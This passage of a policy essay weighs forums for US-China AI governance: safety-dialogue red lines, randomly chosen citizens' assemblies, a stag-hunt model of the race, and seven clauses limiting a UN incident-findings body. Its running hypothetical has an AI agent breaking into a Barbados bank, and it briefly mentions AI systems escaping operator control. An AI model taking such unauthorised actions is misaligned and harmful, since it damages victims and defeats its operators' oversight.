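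The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023 and brings together leading Chinese and Western scientists. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, participants agreed on several "red lines" for AI systems, including that no system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that none should carry out serious cyberattacks on its own. Later meetings in Venice and Shanghai produced further joint statements.

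The Beijing statement was an achievement because Chinese and Western experts publicly agreed on specific dangers two months before their governments held an official meeting. Their agreement made it harder to claim that only one side worried about extreme risks. But it is hard to identify a government rule that resulted from the statement, and AI models were hacking into websites by 2026. The scientists could propose limits but had no way to make developers follow them.

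In the Singapore Consensus of 2025, more than 100 contributors from 11 countries agreed on research priorities for assessing the risks of AI systems, building systems that people can trust, and controlling them after release. Staff from leading American developers and researchers from Chinese institutions attended the conference behind it. Research priorities are easier to agree on than prohibitions because nobody has to stop doing anything. A shared list may still save money and prevent duplication, particularly on tests that both countries need.

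Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, describes the Singapore Consensus and similar efforts as largely moving in isolation and hopes that the UN Dialogue will connect them. A formal connection would give the scientists a larger audience, but they could also lose American participants if Washington came to see their meetings as part of the UN's work.

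### A witness chosen by lot

Landemore has favoured random selection for AI governance since at least 2023, when she, Andrew Sorota and Audrey Tang argued for it in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Tang proposed an assembly independent of the labs and national governments. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but any of them can catch a hare alone.

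An assembly might help by making each country more confident that its rival will slow down. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a slowdown by both the United States and China is worth 4 to each. Racing on is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down if it sees more than a 75% chance that its rival will do the same. A trusted witness who raised the country's estimate of that chance from 60% to 80% would change its decision without forcing it to do anything.

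The argument depends on how much a lead is worth. If racing past a rival that has slowed down is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, and a witness cannot help. Landemore and Tang think a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead because the race might ruin everyone, including the winner. Trump's opposition to rules that could constrain AI suggests he would value such a lead at 5.

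Landemore and Tang expect outside evaluators to supply the evidence, but they doubt that a rival government would trust evaluators the labs had brought in. Randomly chosen people have no such tie to the labs, but they cannot inspect a model themselves, so somebody has to explain the evidence to them. A suspicious government would ask who ran the draw and who wrote the briefings, much as it would ask who chose the members of an expert panel.

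The assembly would also allocate seats by population, so 100 members would include about 17 Chinese and four Americans. China would have its own reasons to stay away. It would have to let ordinary citizens discuss AI policy with foreigners without instructions, and Tang, who co-wrote the plan, is Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

Neither government could stop an assembly from meeting elsewhere, though. *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?* (Patel and Wilson, 2025) reports that by March 2025 organisers were setting up a Global Citizens' Assembly, initially on climate. Getting anyone to listen to it is harder. In Brussels, 45 citizens and 15 members of the regional parliament regularly propose policies together, but even there such assemblies depend on political institutions for money and standing, and politicians are often free to ignore them (*Prove pratiche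 di democrazia*, Internazionale, 2026).

In an earlier essay, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore accepts some of this dependence. She would start with a quick online consultation on the developers' platforms, then hold live online discussions, and finish with national assemblies and a global one that the UN would convene. The result would not be legally binding, but countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint research or chip supplies. This threat is weak against the United States, which decides who may buy many of the most advanced chips.

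Developers already consult the public when they can choose the question and decide what to do with the answer. Landemore lists several examples:

- In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles for an AI model from about 1,000 Americans.
- OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to develop ways of gathering public input.
- Meta held online discussions in 2022 with nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries, about harassment in virtual reality.

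She complains that Anthropic nevertheless had a small internal team write the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. Nothing in this record shows that a developer would slow down because an assembly asked it to. Frazier (2026) proposes a stronger incentive in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three model constitutions, and a developer that adopted none of them would lose access to federal contracts that required one. Most developers would probably comply, but the scheme is national and gives China no reason to act.

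The assembly's mandate could also grow to include finding fault. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies might review whether institutions acted legitimately. Choosing members at random would not make developers or governments more willing to accept a finding against them. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI, more cautiously, is trying to add citizens' discussions to existing international meetings, including the UN Dialogue. Governments can accept that more easily because they would still run the meetings.

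### Seven clauses, one at a time

A forum's founders can try to reassure a reluctant party by adding clauses to the founding text. These seven restrict what a forum can do, who can sit in it, or how it can change:

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| No assignment of blame | Reports describe what happened and do not judge who was at fault. |
| No recommendations | Reports contain no advice on policy or on a developer's conduct. |
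| Personal capacity | Members take instructions from no government or employer. |
| Right to object to nominees | Each country with a frontier developer may strike out three names. |
| Confidential records | Information stays secret unless the party that supplied it agrees to publication. |
| Expiry date | The body closes after three years unless its members renew it. |
| Consent before any new power | A new power applies only to states that have accepted it. |

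Suppose an American developer's AI agent breaks into a bank in Barbados, as in Mottley's example. The UN findings body investigates with the bank's records but not the developer's, because the developer and the US government refuse to cooperate. The body still publishes a report, in which it names the developer, calls it negligent and recommends stricter testing. Barbados is satisfied, but the US government calls the report an overreach.

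The founders start by removing the power to assign blame. The report can then cover how the agent got into the bank but not whether the developer was careless. This makes the report less useful in a lawsuit, which pleases the developer and annoys Barbados. The change protects the developer less than it seems to, because readers who learn that its staff ignored three warnings will decide for themselves whether it was careless.

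Removing the forum's recommendations addresses the American worry that the UN will regulate AI. It also spares developers a repeat of what followed the World Commission on Dams, when campaigners tried to make the commission's advice a condition for loans. But it creates a new objection from small states such as Barbados, which may have wanted advice on how to respond to the break-in because they don't have the experts the United States has.

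In the next design, members serve in a personal capacity, so an American scientist can join without committing Washington to the report. But this may not reassure Americans about Chinese members, since Guest and colleagues expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections on average. Barbados worries instead that governments will find it easier to disown a report their own officials did not sign.

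A right to object to nominees lets Washington and Beijing remove people they consider hostile, but it has to be limited. If each of the UN's 193 members could strike out one name, 40 of them could empty a list of 40. With three objections each, the United States and China could remove at most six names. Ukraine, which abstained in February because of a Russian nominee, would get no objections because it has no frontier developer, and it would have good reason to resent a clause that gives this right to other states.

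Confidentiality is the change most likely to get information from the developer, which can then supply its logs without exposing them to rivals and hackers. American export controls might still prevent foreign members from seeing everything. Barbados and outside researchers will object that they cannot check whether the report reflects the evidence. Guest and colleagues suggest a partial solution for their dialogues, hiding who said what but publishing a joint summary. The body could also let the bank read the part about its own systems.

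An expiry date reassures governments that fear a permanent regulator, but it tempts the developer to stall for three years. The rule for renewal matters as much as the date. In 2017, Russia blocked the renewal of the joint investigation in Syria. The United States can likewise close the UN body after one unwelcome report if renewal needs everyone's consent, but if a majority is enough, the expiry date gives the United States little protection.

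The last clause requires consent before the forum gains any new power. Syria and Russia had no such protection in the OPCW. The clause would address the American fear that a modest mandate will grow. It would disappoint Barbados, which gave up findings of fault at the start and could not get them back without American consent. Washington might still distrust the clause, because the General Assembly can replace one resolution with another. A treaty would be firmer but could take years to negotiate.

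After all seven changes, the body looks much like the UN's existing scientific panel, plus access to confidential incident records. This is discouraging, because the United States voted against that panel's members. The clauses the panel lacks might have changed that vote, but more likely the United States doesn't want the UN to do this work at all. The founders could move the body out of the UN and give the United States and China equal delegations. That would probably persuade the United States to join, but it would leave out Barbados.

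### What it costs to get both powers into the room

The best argument for a weak mandate is that useful institutions often start small. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary first published in Forbes, cites civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance as examples. It finds that governments with very different systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI systems that escape their operators' control. It also finds that China, California and New York already require developers to report serious incidents, so an international channel could forward some of those reports.

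Supporters of a small forum often value it because it might grow, but that prospect makes parties such as the United States reluctant to join. Founders who promise the United States that the forum will never grow, while telling others that it will, are likely to lose the trust of at least one side.

A forum that stays weak may achieve as little as the Internet Governance Forum. An AI incident channel could be just as ineffective if nobody answers it, or if each side reports only incidents the other has already noticed. But a weak forum may still be worth having if the alternative is no contact during an emergency. Its supporters should judge it by whether warnings arrive in time, a harder test than whether delegations keep attending.

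Parity involves a similar trade-off. Most of the leading developers are in the United States or China, so a meeting of those two countries could restrain most of the dangerous models, and secrets could be easier to keep than at a meeting of 190 countries. Singer accepts that some protections, such as better security at biological laboratories, have to be global, but wants the two powers to build the foundation first. Countries that join later would have to accept a foundation they did not help design.

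Their absence would also weaken the talks. If an AI agent hacks a bank in Barbados, the bank has half the evidence, and American and Chinese officials may not hear of the attack unless somebody in Barbados can report it. Including a few people from other countries in the talks would help, as it did in the test-ban talks of 1962. An easier improvement would be to pass each alert to any country where the incident is causing damage. Washington and Beijing might accept this because the victims will usually find out anyway. But the two governments would want to remove technical details first, and might argue for days about which ones.
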